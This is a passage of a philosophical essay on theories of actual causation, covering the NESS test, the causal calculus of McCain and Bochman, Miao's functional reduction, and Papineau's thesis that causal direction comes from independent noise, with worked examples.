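Halpern ran into the same difficulty with a poisoned victim who dies of something else first. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he agrees that it matters whether the victim was alive when the poison took effect, but doesn't see how this helps the NESS test on the most obvious definitions of "sufficient". It doesn't help because anyone who is not alive when the poison takes effect is already dead, so the poison guarantees that the victim will be dead by the evening either way. The condition that the victim was still alive is therefore needed for *causal* sufficiency but not for *lawful* sufficiency, which is all the function captures.

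The problem isn't limited to causes that arrive too late. To illustrate weak necessity, Beckers uses an equation that could describe a radio with two batteries and a switch:

P = (S and L) or (not S and R)

The radio plays (P = 1) if the switch points left and the left battery is charged, or if the switch points right and the right battery is charged. Suppose both batteries are charged and the switch points left. The equation suggests two laws, and only the one about the left battery applies. But two charged batteries guarantee that the radio plays whichever way the switch points, while one charged battery alone does not. So {L = 1, R = 1} is a sufficient set that needs both of its members, and the right battery is a direct NESS-cause of the radio playing even though it is disconnected. The Counterfactual NESS definition gives the same result, since an empty right battery would not have caused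 the radio to play.

The usual remedy is to add variables. For the fires, let H be 1 if the southern fire reaches a house that is still standing. Then H = B and not A, and E = A or H. If both fires come, H is 0, and no chain leads from the southern fire to the ruins. For the radio, we can add a variable for the current from each battery. In the story of Suzy and Billy, SH and BH serve the same purpose.

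Sometimes adding values to the variables is enough. Suppose that a major and a sergeant both order their soldiers to advance, and the soldiers always obey the higher rank. If each officer can only order an advance or stay silent, the soldiers advance when either officer orders it ("A or B"), and both orders are causes. If each officer can also order a retreat, the sergeant's order is no longer sufficient, because the major could have overruled it. Only the major's order is then a cause. Beckers reports that this is the majority opinion about such cases.

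Wright's most controversial verdict also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a motion needs 20 votes, and one shareholder casts 20 for it and another casts 10. Wright counts the smaller shareholder as a cause too, because the 10 votes and *at least* 10 of the other 20 form a sufficient set, and both are necessary for its sufficiency. Puppe disagrees. In a model where each shareholder votes for the motion or abstains, the result depends only on the larger shareholder, so the smaller one doesn't appear in the equation. But if we add a variable for the total that a clerk reads out, the smaller shareholder's votes help to make it 30, and a total of 30 is sufficient for the motion to pass. The smaller shareholder is then a NESS-cause, as Wright wants.

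A single structural equation therefore contains less information than the causal laws behind it. A whole model can make up for this if it has the right variables and values. But to choose them, we have to know, for example, that a fire can't burn a house that has already burnt down, or that the switch disconnects one of the batteries. These are facts about the causal laws, so we can write equations if we know the laws, but we can't always recover the laws from a given equation. One alternative is to state each law as a separate rule instead of merging them into one function. Alexander Bochman does this in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting* (2018), which restates the NESS idea in a logic of causal rules.

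## Equations read as rules that produce their effects

A structural equation might also be a set of rules, each of which takes some facts as given and yields another. One such rule is "The switch's being closed causes the light to be on." It runs in one direction and doesn't specify what would have happened if the switch had been open. If equations get their causal content from such rules, they may not need a theory of counterfactuals, and laws can stay separate even where a single function would merge them.

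The rules come from research in the 1990s on how a computer program could reason about the results of actions. McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, proposed a formal language for them, the *causal calculus*. Earlier programs often relied on *state constraints*, such as "in every state in which the switch is closed, the light is on". If somebody turns the light off by unscrewing the bulb, this constraint implies that the switch is open. A program that treats everything implied by an action and the constraints as an effect of the action will conclude that unscrewing the bulb opens the switch. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, attributes this mistake to confusing causal and non-causal grounds.

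### Worlds that the rules determine

A causal rule has the form A ⇒ B, which we read as "A causes B". A *world* assigns true or false to each proposition in the theory, and a rule is *active* in a world if its left-hand side is true there. A world is acceptable if it is the only world in which the right-hand sides of its active rules are all true.

A world fails this test if an active rule yields something false there, or if the world contains a fact that the active rules don't yield. The second condition builds in the assumption that every fact has a cause, which McCain calls the principle of universal causation.

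Bochman and Lifschitz (2015), in *Pearl's Causality in a Logical Setting*, translate Pearl's models into such rules. Their basic translation covers models in which every variable is either true or false. An equation E = F, where F is a combination of other variables, becomes two rules, F ⇒ E and not F ⇒ not E, because Pearl's functions determine when a variable is false as well as when it is true. An exogenous variable A gets the rules A ⇒ A and not A ⇒ not A, so either value counts as its own cause and needs no other. Bochman and Lifschitz prove that the acceptable worlds are exactly the solutions of the equations.

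For the switch and the light, let A be true if the switch is closed and E be true if the light is on. The equation E = A, with A exogenous, gives four rules:

- A ⇒ E
- not A ⇒ not E
- A ⇒ A
- not A ⇒ not A

We can test the four possible worlds one at a time.

| World | What the active rules yield | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch closed, light on | Light on, switch closed | Yes |
| Switch closed, light off | Light on, switch closed | No |
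| Switch open, light on | Light off, switch open | No |
| Switch open, light off | Light off, switch open | Yes |

To represent unscrewing the bulb, we remove both rules with E on the right and add True ⇒ not E, which is active in every world. The rules for A remain, so two worlds are acceptable. The light is off in both, but the switch is closed in one and open in the other, so unscrewing the bulb no longer opens the switch.

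The equation A = E, with E exogenous, gives different rules: E ⇒ A, not E ⇒ not A, E ⇒ E and not E ⇒ not E. The table compares the acceptable worlds for the two equations.

| | E = A | A = E |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Closed and on, or open and off | Closed and on, or open and off |
| We set the light to off | Switch closed or open | Switch open |
| We set the switch to open | Light off | Light on or off |

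### Where the direction sits

Without an intervention, the two sets of rules accept the same worlds, so those worlds can't determine the direction. Bochman and Lifschitz show that we can describe the acceptable worlds in ordinary logic by a set of formulas called the *completion*, which makes each proposition true exactly when one of its rules is active. For both of our rule sets, the completion amounts to "A if and only if E", which is symmetrical. But to intervene on the light, we have to know which rules have E on the right so that we can remove them, and we can't recover that from the completion.

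The direction also depends on leaving out contraposition, the familiar principle that "if A then E" implies "if not E then not A". If A ⇒ E implied not E ⇒ not A, the second rule would remain when we removed the rules for E, and unscrewing the bulb would again open the switch. Bochman (2018), in *On Laws and Counterfactuals in Causal Reasoning*, notes that causal rules satisfy almost all the usual principles of inference, but not this one or the principle that everything follows from itself.

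Counterfactuals arise only when we change the rules. To evaluate "if the light had been off, the switch would have been open", Bochman changes the rules as he would for an intervention and checks whether the switch is open in every acceptable world that results. For a claim about a particular occasion, he also holds the exogenous variables at their actual values. The answers agree with Pearl's definition of counterfactuals, and the method doesn't require ranking worlds by closeness.

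Like the NESS test, this reading has the advantage of letting us describe how an effect came about without first asking what would have happened otherwise. If the switch is closed, the rule A ⇒ E produces the light, and the rule for an open switch plays no part. But that inactive rule still has counterfactual implications, as Wright's causal laws do.

### Do rules contain more than counterfactuals?

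Bochman argues that rules can also differ when they support all the same counterfactuals. In the example of the fires that reach a house from the north at noon and from the south at four, we can write the law for the southern fire as "fire from the south and none from the north ⇒ ruins". This rule isn't active when both fires come, so the southern fire is not a cause. If the fires arrive together, we drop the condition about the north, and both are causes. A theorem of Bochman's implies that these two sets of rules support the same counterfactuals. So if we are right to judge the cases differently, counterfactuals alone don't determine which events are causes.

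To keep the two sets apart, Bochman has to restrict what we can derive from a rule when we look for actual causes. Normally, if A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, we expect "A or B" ⇒ C. With this principle, we could combine the rule for the northern fire with the conditional rule for the southern one and derive "fire from the south ⇒ ruins", which would make the late fire a cause.

In a review of Bochman's 2021 book *A Logical Theory of Causality*, published under the same title, Zhang doubts that we should give up the principle. The disputed case is abstract, but a train can illustrate it. The points send the train along the left or right track, and it reaches the station either way. If we write one rule for each track, then on Bochman's account the setting of the points was a cause of the train's arrival. Zhang replies that it is reasonable to deny that something is a cause if it can't make a difference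 to the outcome in any circumstances.

Zhang also objects to a principle that Bochman keeps. In Zhang's example, two professors must both approve a thesis for it to pass, and the second always copies the first. The rules are "first approves ⇒ second approves" and "first and second approve ⇒ pass". Bochman's logic lets us derive "first approves ⇒ pass", so the second professor's approval is superfluous and does not count as a cause. Zhang is confident that it is a cause. If somebody had made the second professor reject the thesis, it would have failed, but the derived rule implies that it would still have passed.

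Zhang therefore prefers a logic that keeps the principle about "or" and drops the one that makes the second professor superfluous, because that logic preserves every difference that an intervention could reveal. This is probably right about the professors. But on that logic, rules with the same counterfactuals no longer lead to different conclusions about the fires, and we would again have to add a variable to tell the two cases apart. Whether rules contain more than counterfactuals therefore depends on which principles govern them, and Zhang uses interventions to choose those principles.

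### What "causes" means in a rule

McCain says that the dissertation doesn't attempt to analyse the causal relation. It gives a rule A ⇒ B two readings. The strong reading is that A causes B, and the weak reading is that whenever A is true, something causes B, though perhaps not A. Suppose one switch controls two lamps. Whenever the first lamp is on, the switch causes the second to be on, so the rule "first lamp on ⇒ second lamp on" is correct on the weak reading but wrong on the strong one.

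McCain's semantics suits both readings, because it determines which worlds are possible but doesn't give truth conditions for rules. The weak reading is enough for prediction and planning but not for explanation, since we would explain why the second lamp is on by the fact that the first lamp is on.

It is also not enough for structural equations. If we switch the first lamp on with a battery, we remove the rules for that lamp but keep the rule from the first lamp to the second. The remaining rules then imply that the second lamp comes on too, which is false. To use Bochman and Lifschitz's translation, we must already have chosen rules that are correct on the strong reading, and the calculus leaves that reading unexplained.

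Even "A causes B" can't be the meaning of every rule. One of the four rules for the light is A ⇒ A, and nobody thinks that a closed switch causes itself to be closed. If a theory's only rule is Q ⇒ Q, the only acceptable world is one in which Q is true, because "not Q" would have no cause. *CP-logic* (2009), which presents a rival language of causal rules, calls this "spontaneous generation" and excludes it. McCain treats such rules as a way to exempt some facts from needing a cause. This is sensible, but it means that the arrow stands for causation in some rules and for an exemption from needing a cause in others.

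*Causality, Modality and Explanation* (2008) argues instead for reading the arrow as "explains". Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, connect it with Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. We can deduce that the planets are nearby from the fact that they don't twinkle and the generalization that heavenly bodies that don't twinkle are nearby. But their being nearby is why they don't twinkle, so only the reverse deduction explains anything. This is a good description of what the arrow adds to deduction, but it doesn't reduce causation, because in Aristotle's account a proper explanation must follow the causal order.

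The arrow also has a possible-worlds semantics, though not one based on closeness. Bochman and Lifschitz report that we can treat A ⇒ B as valid if, whenever A is true in one world, B is true in every world related to that one. This semantics is useful for proving which rules follow from which, but it doesn't explain causation because it gives no non-causal account of the relation between worlds.

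### What constrains the choice of rules

The acceptable worlds have to match the combinations of facts that can occur, and we can check this without knowing any causes. But E = A and A = E pass the check equally well. Laws of nature don't settle the choice either, as Bochman and Lifschitz's own example of a gas in a closed container makes clear. Let P be its pressure, V its volume and T its absolute temperature. The ideal gas law, PV = cT with c constant, gives them two structural equations:

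- P = cT/V
- V = cT/P

If we fix the volume, we strike out the equation for V, and doubling the temperature from 300 to 600 kelvin then doubles the pressure. If we fix the pressure instead, the same heating doubles the volume. The model has no equation for T because a heater sets the temperature from outside. The gas law could equally be written as T = PV/c. In a bicycle pump, a fast push on the piston warms the air, so treating the temperature as exogenous would be a mistake there. Bochman and Lifschitz say only that their choice is natural "in this particular setup", and it is natural because we know what heaters and rigid walls do to a gas.

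Interventions provably constrain the rules tightly. Under some restrictions that fit Pearl's models, two theories agree about every intervention exactly when each follows from the other in the logic of causal rules. But an intervention on the light is *defined* as the removal of the rules for the light. To apply the theorem to real switches and bulbs, we have to know which physical act removes those rules and leaves the others in place.

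A more recent foundation for the calculus doesn't supply this knowledge. *Causal Reasoning from Almost First Principles* starts from the principle that we should accept a proposition if and only if some rule with accepted premises yields it. Applying this principle requires already having the rules. Two people could both satisfy it, one with the rules for E = A and the other with the rules for A = E.

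### Miao's reduction to functions

In *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, Miao (2023) claims to reduce causation, and defines it without mentioning interventions, agents or causes. The causal calculus is not presented as a reduction of causation.

Miao starts with a set of possible worlds that each give every variable a value. X *determines* Y if any two of these worlds with the same value of X also have the same value of Y, so that a single function gives the value of Y from the value of X in every world. X influences Y when X determines Y, and a value of X causes a value of Y when the function maps the first to the second. A causal model adds arrows that form no loops and, for each endogenous variable, a function that gives its value from the values of its parents.

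The definition of "determines" is non-causal, but it often holds in both directions. In the two worlds that satisfy E = A, the switch and the light determine each other. Miao attributes the asymmetry of causation to functions that take different inputs to the same output. If y = x², we can work out y from x but not x from y, since 2 and −2 both give 4. This doesn't explain the asymmetry between the switch and the light, because there each input has its own output.

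Miao's definition can even give the wrong direction of influence. Suppose a display shows whether a room is warm or cold and whether it is damp or dry. The display determines the temperature, because no two worlds have the same display and different temperatures, but the temperature alone doesn't determine the display. So if these are our only two variables, the display influences the temperature on this definition, but not the reverse.

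Miao's answer to cases of this sort is to add variables. A thermometer normally reads high exactly when the room is warm, but somebody may put it in cold water:

| Room | Thermometer in cold water? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | No | Low |
| Warm | No | High |
| Cold | Yes | Low |
| Warm | Yes | Low |

The room's temperature and the water together determine the reading, but the reading and the water don't determine the temperature, since a thermometer in cold water reads low whether the room is warm or cold. The arrow should therefore run from temperature to reading, and we can see this from the table without causal words. Similarly, if the display is faulty in some of our worlds, the reading no longer determines the temperature.

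This is the most promising part of the proposal, but it works because cold water affects the thermometer and not the room's temperature. If we had instead added a heater that is on exactly when the room is warm, the reading would still have determined the temperature. Miao therefore needs a non-causal reason to add the water rather than the heater. One could include every variable, but then, as Russell pointed out about Newtonian mechanics, earlier states are functions of later ones as well as the reverse.

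Any two of a light, an object and its shadow determine the third, so Miao relies on how models fit together to settle the causal direction. A factory determines what the object is like. If the light and the shadow determined it as well, two separate functions would determine the object, and people dislike such models. Miao calls this dislike "unjustified" and takes it as a basic preference. The argument also assumes that the arrow runs from the factory to the object, so it derives one causal direction from another.

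Miao acknowledges that different models can allow exactly the same worlds, so the worlds don't determine the arrows. Miao also says that an incorrect model, such as one in which cancer causes smoking, is still a causal model because it uses functions. This suggests that the account explains the form of a causal claim but not what makes it true. The form also isn't unique to causal claims. As Miao notes, the heights of the pupils in a class determine their average height, but few people would say that they cause it.

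Miao defines the mathematical notion of a causal model without causal terms, so the word "reduction" is justified for that notion. Miao criticizes Pearl's definition as circular because intervention is a causal concept. But Pearl's formal interventions only rewrite equations, so Miao's definition is less of an advance than it seems. The harder problem, which both face, is to explain why the functions run in only one direction.

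Miao's way of writing interventions illustrates the problem. We add a variable D with the values "none", 0 and 1. If D is "none", the light depends on the switch as usual, and otherwise the light has the value of D. The switch and D now determine the light, but the light and D don't determine the switch, because D = 0 turns the light off whatever the switch's position. The functions therefore run from the switch to the light, which is the right direction, but they would run the other way if we had attached D to the switch. Whether to attach D to the light or the switch depends on which of them unscrewing a bulb affects, and Miao's definitions don't settle that.

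## Deriving the direction of equations from laws and independent noise

Functions alone don't determine whether a dead bulb interferes with the light or with the switch, but statistics might. Suppose 220 houses each have one lamp. Half the switches are closed, and one bulb in ten is dead, whatever the position of its switch. A lamp is on if its switch is closed and its bulb works. So 99 lamps are on, and another 11 have a closed switch but a dead bulb.

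We can also write the switch as a function of the lamp. The switch is closed if the lamp is on or if N is true, where N means "the switch is closed and the bulb is dead". This function fits every house too. But N is true in 11 of the 121 dark houses and in none of the 99 lit ones, so N isn't independent of the lamp. The extra factor in the original function, the state of the bulb, is independent of the switch.

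Papineau thinks that the direction of causation consists in differences of this kind. His thesis is about structures of deterministic laws that are recursive and whose noise terms are probabilistically independent. To be a cause of Y, he holds, is to be an ancestor of Y in some structure of this kind. Each law in such a structure has the form

Xᵢ = F(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The function F can differ from law to law. The noise term eᵢ covers everything else that fixes the value of Xᵢ, down to microscopic detail. X is an ancestor of Y if we can get from X to Y by moving from the right-hand side of a law to its left-hand side one or more times. The independence of the noise terms is supposed to supply the direction, so the laws don't need a direction of their own. Papineau takes no view on what laws are.

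Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, credits the idea to the economist Herbert Simon and the sociologist Hubert Blalock, who worked on it in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1953 Simon proposed to find the causal order of a set of variables from the order in which we can solve their equations. If some of the equations determine some of the variables on their own, those variables come first, and the variables we can compute only from them come later. But the order of solution depends on how we write the equations, and rearranging the equations for Pearl's circuit reversed it. Independent noise could rule out one of the two orders. Papineau (1988), in *Response to Ehring's 'Papineau on Causal Asymmetry'*, noted that researchers already rely on this condition, since they interpret regression coefficients causally only if the error terms are independent.

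### Why correlations aren't enough

Papineau wants to explain why scientists can infer causes from correlations. Suppose anxiety and weight are uncorrelated in some population, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. Researchers would conclude that anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure and have no causal link with each other. They rely on Reichenbach's principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, and on faithfulness, which implies that uncorrelated quantities have no causal link.

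The researchers must also assume that they haven't left out a common cause. If social class affected both anxiety and blood pressure, the correlations could be the same even if anxiety had no effect. (Statisticians call this assumption causal sufficiency, but it has nothing to do with Wright's notion.)

Pearl has called the match between causes and correlations that these principles describe "a gift from the gods". Papineau (2021), in *The Causal Structure of Reality*, thinks the match must follow from what causation is. He finds the idea that they match by coincidence as hard to believe as the idea that temperature and the average energy of molecules just happen to go together.

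Probabilistic theories explain the match by reducing causation to correlations. I.J. Good in the early 1960s and Patrick Suppes in 1970 proposed, roughly, that an earlier event causes a later one if the two are positively correlated and the correlation doesn't disappear when we hold still earlier factors fixed. Later versions do without the order in time. One of them, which Papineau adapts from Hausman's work, is that X causes Y exactly when

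- X is correlated with Y;
- any quantity that is correlated with X is also correlated with Y; and
- at least one quantity is correlated with Y but not with X.

By this test, weight counts as a cause of high blood pressure and not the reverse, because anxiety is correlated with blood pressure but not with weight. The definition doesn't mention causes, and a defender can also deal with omitted common causes without mentioning causation, by counting only the patterns that remain however many further quantities we include.

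Papineau, in *Metaphysics over Methodology*, once defended a reduction of this kind. He now rejects it because of an example that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Let B be the dose of the pill, P a measure of pregnancy and T a measure of clotting, all as differences from the average:

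- B = e_B
- P = −B + e_P
- T = B + P + e_T

Substituting the equation for P into the equation for T cancels the B terms and gives T = e_P + e_T. So pills and thrombosis are uncorrelated, although pills affect thrombosis by two routes. Pregnancy is still correlated with both. A researcher who relied on faithfulness would conclude that pills and thrombosis are independent causes of pregnancy.

Such an exact balance would be very unlikely, so researchers can reasonably ignore the possibility. But if causation is nothing more than a pattern of correlations, the balance has to be impossible, not just unlikely, and nothing about pills or blood clots rules it out. On Papineau's thesis, the pills are a cause of thrombosis because B is an ancestor of T in the equations, whether or not the coefficients cancel.

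His other objection is that correlations can establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but not that it caused a particular person's cancer. Suppose Jane Doe smokes and has lung cancer. Perhaps a strong immune system protected her from the smoke, and asbestos caused her cancer. To find out, we need to know what other factors there are and how they combine, which we can learn from a set of laws but not from a correlation between smoking and cancer.

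### Weight, anxiety and blood pressure

Papineau's main example of 2025 uses the three quantities above. Let W be weight, A anxiety and H hypertension, or high blood pressure:

- W = e_W
- A = e_A
- H = aW + bA + e_H

Suppose that a and b are both 1, and that the three noise terms are independent with a variance of 1. We can rearrange the equations so that blood pressure comes first:

- H = e\*_H
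- W = H + e\*_W
- A = H + e\*_A

These equations put the same constraints on W, A and H, as long as the new noise terms are the following mixtures of the old ones:

| New noise term | In terms of the old ones |
|---|---|
| e\*_H | e_W + e_A + e_H |
| e\*_W | −e_A − e_H |
| e\*_A | −e_W − e_H |

To find the covariance of two mixtures, we multiply their coefficients for each old noise term and add the products. For e\*_H and e\*_W this gives (1 × 0) + (1 × −1) + (1 × −1) = −2. The covariance of e\*_H and e\*_A is also −2, and that of e\*_W and e\*_A is 1. None of these is zero, so the new noise terms aren't independent, and the thesis gives us no reason to think that blood pressure affects weight.

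The difference matters for prediction. If someone's weight is 3 units above average, we can use the original equations to predict a blood pressure 3 units above average, because the other influences are independent of weight and average out to zero. We can't use the rearranged equation W = H + e\*_W in the same way to predict a weight 3 above average from a blood pressure 3 above average, because people with high blood pressure tend to have negative values of e\*_W. If the three original noise terms have the same distribution, the average weight at that blood pressure is only 1 above the overall average.

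### Why correlated variables share ancestry

If the thesis is right, Papineau can derive the principle that correlated quantities have a causal link, instead of assuming it. The derivation uses a theorem from Pearl's *Causality*, and goes roughly like this:

1. We can compute the value of any variable in the structure from its own noise term and the noise terms of its ancestors.
2. If neither of two variables is an ancestor of the other, and they have no ancestor in common, then we compute them from two sets of noise terms that don't overlap.
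3. Quantities computed from separate sets of independent noise terms are themselves independent.
4. So if two variables are correlated, one is an ancestor of the other or they share an ancestor.

Weight depends only on e_W and anxiety only on e_A, so weight and anxiety are independent. Suppose heart rate, K, also depends on anxiety, by the law K = A + e_K. Heart rate and blood pressure are then correlated, because both depend on e_A. Among people with the same level of anxiety, heart rate varies only with e_K and blood pressure only with e_W and e_H, so the correlation disappears. The derivation also explains why holding a common cause fixed removes the correlation between its effects.

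None of these steps involves causation. We introduce it only by adding the thesis that causal ancestry is ancestry in the laws. This thesis doesn't imply faithfulness, and the example of the pills shows that it shouldn't. Variables with shared ancestry will usually be correlated, but their coefficients can cancel, leaving them uncorrelated.

The thesis also explains some correlations that have no causal explanation. Among people with the same blood pressure, weight and anxiety are negatively correlated, because those who aren't anxious must have some other reason for their blood pressure, often their weight. Selecting people by blood pressure makes the noise terms for weight and anxiety dependent on each other, so the laws no longer have independent noise in this group.

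Elliott Sober's example of bread prices in London and water levels in Venice is harder. Both have risen for two centuries, so they are correlated from year to year, though neither affects the other. The laws that produce this correlation relate each year's price to the previous year's price, and each year's water level to the previous year's level. Papineau replies that his thesis is only about laws that relate features of the *same* year. This restriction can also be stated without mentioning causes, though its main justification seems to be that it gives the right answer.

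### The same variables in the wrong order

Suppose now that the noise terms for weight, anxiety and blood pressure have normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The same three variables then also satisfy these equations:

- H = r₁
- W = H/3 + r₂
- A = H/2 − W/2 + r₃

| Noise term | In terms of the original ones | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | e_W + e_A + e_H | 3 |
| r₂ | (2e_W − e_A − e_H)/3 | 2/3 |
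| r₃ | (e_A − e_H)/2 | 1/2 |

Substitution confirms the equations, since H/3 + r₂ = e_W = W and H/2 − W/2 + r₃ = e_A = A. The covariances of the noise terms are Cov(r₁, r₂) = (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, Cov(r₁, r₃) = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and Cov(r₂, r₃) = (−1 + 1)/6 = 0. The noise terms are therefore independent, because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. By the thesis, then, blood pressure affects weight, and both affect anxiety.

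Here we use a line that gives the average weight of people with a given blood pressure, and that average is a third of H. In the earlier attempt, which failed, we rearranged a different line, H = W + A.

Whether the thesis excludes the wrong order depends on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose that each original noise term is instead +1 or −1, with equal probability. Their variances are still 1 and all the covariances above are still zero. But if r₁ is 3, then all three original terms must be +1, so r₃ must be 0, whereas overall r₃ is 0 only half the time. So r₁ and r₃ are uncorrelated but not independent, and the thesis excludes the wrong order.

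Papineau can't easily dismiss exactly normal distributions as freaks, because he didn't accept that defence from probabilistic theorists in the case of the pills. Also, noise terms are often sums of many small independent influences, which makes their distributions roughly normal.

Papineau admitted in 2022 that the simple thesis fails, and named normal distributions as one reason. In the 2025 paper, Papineau keeps the simple wording but suggests three ways to tighten it. Some of the unwanted structures aren't genuinely lawlike, some can't be embedded in larger structures, and some are built without regard to the distinction between macroscopic and microscopic quantities. The paper doesn't match these replies to particular cases, and leaves the details to chapter 6 of *Causation* (Papineau 2026).

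### Are the wrong equations lawlike?

The reply about laws works well against contrived noise. In the lamp example, N was true in one in eleven of the dark houses and in none of the lit ones. Suppose we pick 9 of the 99 lit houses at random and define N′ as true in those houses and wherever N is true. N′ is now true in one in eleven of the lit houses and one in eleven of the dark ones, so it is independent of the lamp. The switch is still closed exactly when the lamp is on or N′ is true. This is an exceptionless function in the wrong direction with independent noise, but nobody would call it a law, because we picked some of the houses where N′ is true at random.

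The equation W = H/3 + r₂ is less artificial. It follows by algebra from the original laws, so if those are laws it is hard to say why this isn't one. Papineau points out in the 2021 draft that structural equations should hold across populations that differ in how much their noise terms vary, which may help. Suppose that weight varies more in another country, so e_W has a variance of 4. The original equations still hold with independent noise. But r₁ and r₂ now have a covariance of (2 × 4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2, and we would have to change the coefficient from 1/3 to 2/3 to restore independence. The number 1/3 therefore describes how a particular population varies, which seems a good reason not to treat it as part of a law.

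This test doesn't mention causes, but its result depends on which populations exist. In a population where r₁ varied more and r₂ and r₃ stayed the same, the *wrong* equations would keep their coefficients and independent noise, while weight and anxiety would become correlated. If no such populations exist but many like the other country do, the test favors the right order and the reduction succeeds. If the actual populations don't vary enough, we have to ask which populations are possible, and so which influences could change separately, which is close to the question about autonomy we started with.

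### Embedding the equations in a larger system

In 2022 Papineau relied on the second reply. A system of equations is *expandable* if, whatever further correlated variables we add, some larger system includes the original and still has independent noise. He conjectured that only systems in the correct causal order are expandable.

For jointly normal variables this isn't so. Suppose that salt intake, Z, affects blood pressure and accounts for half the variance of e_H, so that e_H = Z + u, where Z and u are independent, normal and equally variable. We can add Z at the end of the wrong order:

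Z = (H − W − A)/2 + r₄

Here r₄ is (Z − u)/2, which is independent of r₁, r₂ and r₃, so the wrong system can be expanded. We can always expand a system of jointly normal variables this way, because the error in the best prediction of a new variable from the earlier variables is independent of those earlier variables.

The wrong order above gives exactly the right correlations, although Papineau had argued that a wrong order would give the wrong ones once we added enough variables. The correlations match because the coefficients cancel. In those equations, weight affects anxiety directly and is also linked with it through blood pressure, and the two contributions to their covariance are −1/2 and +1/2.

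The 2021 draft handles this in a footnote that excludes any order that fits the probabilities only because of such cancelling, provided that some other order fits without it. This removes the wrong order for weight, anxiety and blood pressure without using causal notions, because we can find the cancelling by arithmetic.

Unfortunately, the same rule gives the wrong answer about the pills. Suppose the noise terms in Hesslow's example are normal with a variance of 1. The three variables then also satisfy

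- B = e_B
- T = r₁
- P = −B + T/2 + r₂

where r₁ is now e_P + e_T and r₂ is (e_P − e_T)/2. These noise terms are independent, with variances of 1, 2 and 1/2. Nothing cancels in this system, because pills and thrombosis have no connection in it. In the correct system the two routes do cancel. So the rule excludes the correct system and keeps the one in which thrombosis causes pregnancy.

Papineau believed that this couldn't happen, because putting the variables in the wrong order would make the noise terms for thrombosis and pregnancy dependent. That is often true, but not if the variables are jointly normal. Adding another variable helps only a little. If we include a woman's fertility, which affects pregnancy but is independent of the pill, every possible order needs some cancelling, and the rule excludes none of them.

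The problem arises because means and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution. In that case, independent noise provides no information beyond the correlations, and a theory that adds it to undirected laws will handle failures of faithfulness no better than the probabilistic theories did.

### Macroscopic quantities and microscopic noise

The remaining reply is that the wrong structures mix macroscopic quantities, such as weight, with the microscopic detail in the noise terms. This could exclude r₃, which is half the difference between e_A and e_H, because e_A is the same as A, which is macroscopic. But then it would also exclude the correct equation A = e_A. If e_A counts as microscopic because it sums up many small facts about a person's body, then r₃ does too, because it is built from facts of the same kind.

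We could correctly distinguish e_A from r₃ by saying that e_A contains the microscopic influences on anxiety, while r₃ also contains influences on blood pressure, but this uses the notion of an influence. Papineau's own criterion is that macroscopic quantities are those that aren't gerrymandered and that show lawlike behaviour at their own level. This criterion determines which quantities can appear as W, A and H, but not which combinations of microscopic facts can serve as noise.

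A stricter condition might work, namely that no microscopic event contributes to more than one noise term. Suppose that e_W, e_A and e_H each sum up a separate group of microscopic events, perhaps in different organs. The condition would then exclude the wrong order for blood pressure, because each group contributes to at least two of r₁, r₂ and r₃. It would also exclude the wrong order for the pills, where both r₁ and r₂ combine e_P with e_T. Papineau comes close to this condition when he writes that effects are due to influences we can factorize into independent sources, but he doesn't state it as part of the thesis.

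The condition is non-causal if we can use physics to identify which microscopic events are separate, for example by where they happen. It must also be restricted to earlier microscopic events, because a person's weight leaves traces, and we could also compute it from later ones. The account therefore depends on a difference between earlier and later microscopic events, which a reductionist needs to find in physics.

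### Entropy and the direction of time

Papineau (2014), in *Causation as a thermodynamic phenomenon*, argued that causation is a large-scale phenomenon like the increase of entropy, and not a matter of fundamental physical pushes. The 2025 paper uses the comparison to answer a different worry, whether a structure of laws with independent noise really lies behind every case of causation. When physicists explain why coffee cools or gas spreads out, they typically combine deterministic equations with the assumption that the microscopic initial conditions are probabilistically independent. Since such processes are everywhere, Papineau expects the structures his thesis requires to be everywhere too.

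In Elga's example of Gretta frying an egg, we can treat the motions of the molecules in the pan and the air as unrelated before she cracks the egg. Five minutes later, they are very precisely coordinated. So earlier microscopic conditions are independent in a way that later ones aren't. This is the asymmetry we were looking for, and we can state it in terms of probabilities and time without mentioning causes.

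The analogy is promising but is not yet a derivation. Independence among molecules in a cup of coffee doesn't imply independence between the influences on a person's weight and those on their anxiety, since parents' income could affect both. Papineau would then include income as a variable and look for independence among the remaining influences, but he has to trust that this process ends.

In 2022 Papineau proposed a more specific source of independence, quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a *superposition* of several states, and a definite result appears only when the particle interacts with something large. These results usually occur in unrelated systems, so they should be independent of one another. The superposition always comes before the definite result, and Papineau suggested that this is why noise terms come before the variables they affect.

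Papineau is more doubtful about the last step in the 2021 draft. Unless we simply assume that nothing influences the past, we need a reason why no law can connect a quantum result, once it exists, with *earlier* events. He answers with the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in its own branch of reality. Events before the branching can't depend on one result in particular, because all the results lie in their future. This answer doesn't appeal to causation, but it works only if the many-worlds interpretation is correct.

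Suppose a world contains only two perfectly hard balls, and one hits the other and sets it moving. Papineau's view implies that the collision causes nothing, because this world has no microscopic noise. He accepts this consequence, though many people will dislike it. He says that we can conceive of causation in such a world but that it is impossible, because he is describing what causation turned out to be, not what the word means. Someone who thinks that the first ball obviously moves the second will take this as a reason to reject his view.

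### Chance and entangled particles

The derivation of shared ancestry assumed that the laws are deterministic. If someone builds a bomb that goes off when enough of a radioactive substance decays, the builder causes the explosion, but earlier facts fix only its chance. Two chancy effects of a common cause might then be coordinated even if all the noise terms are independent, since the laws don't fully determine either outcome.

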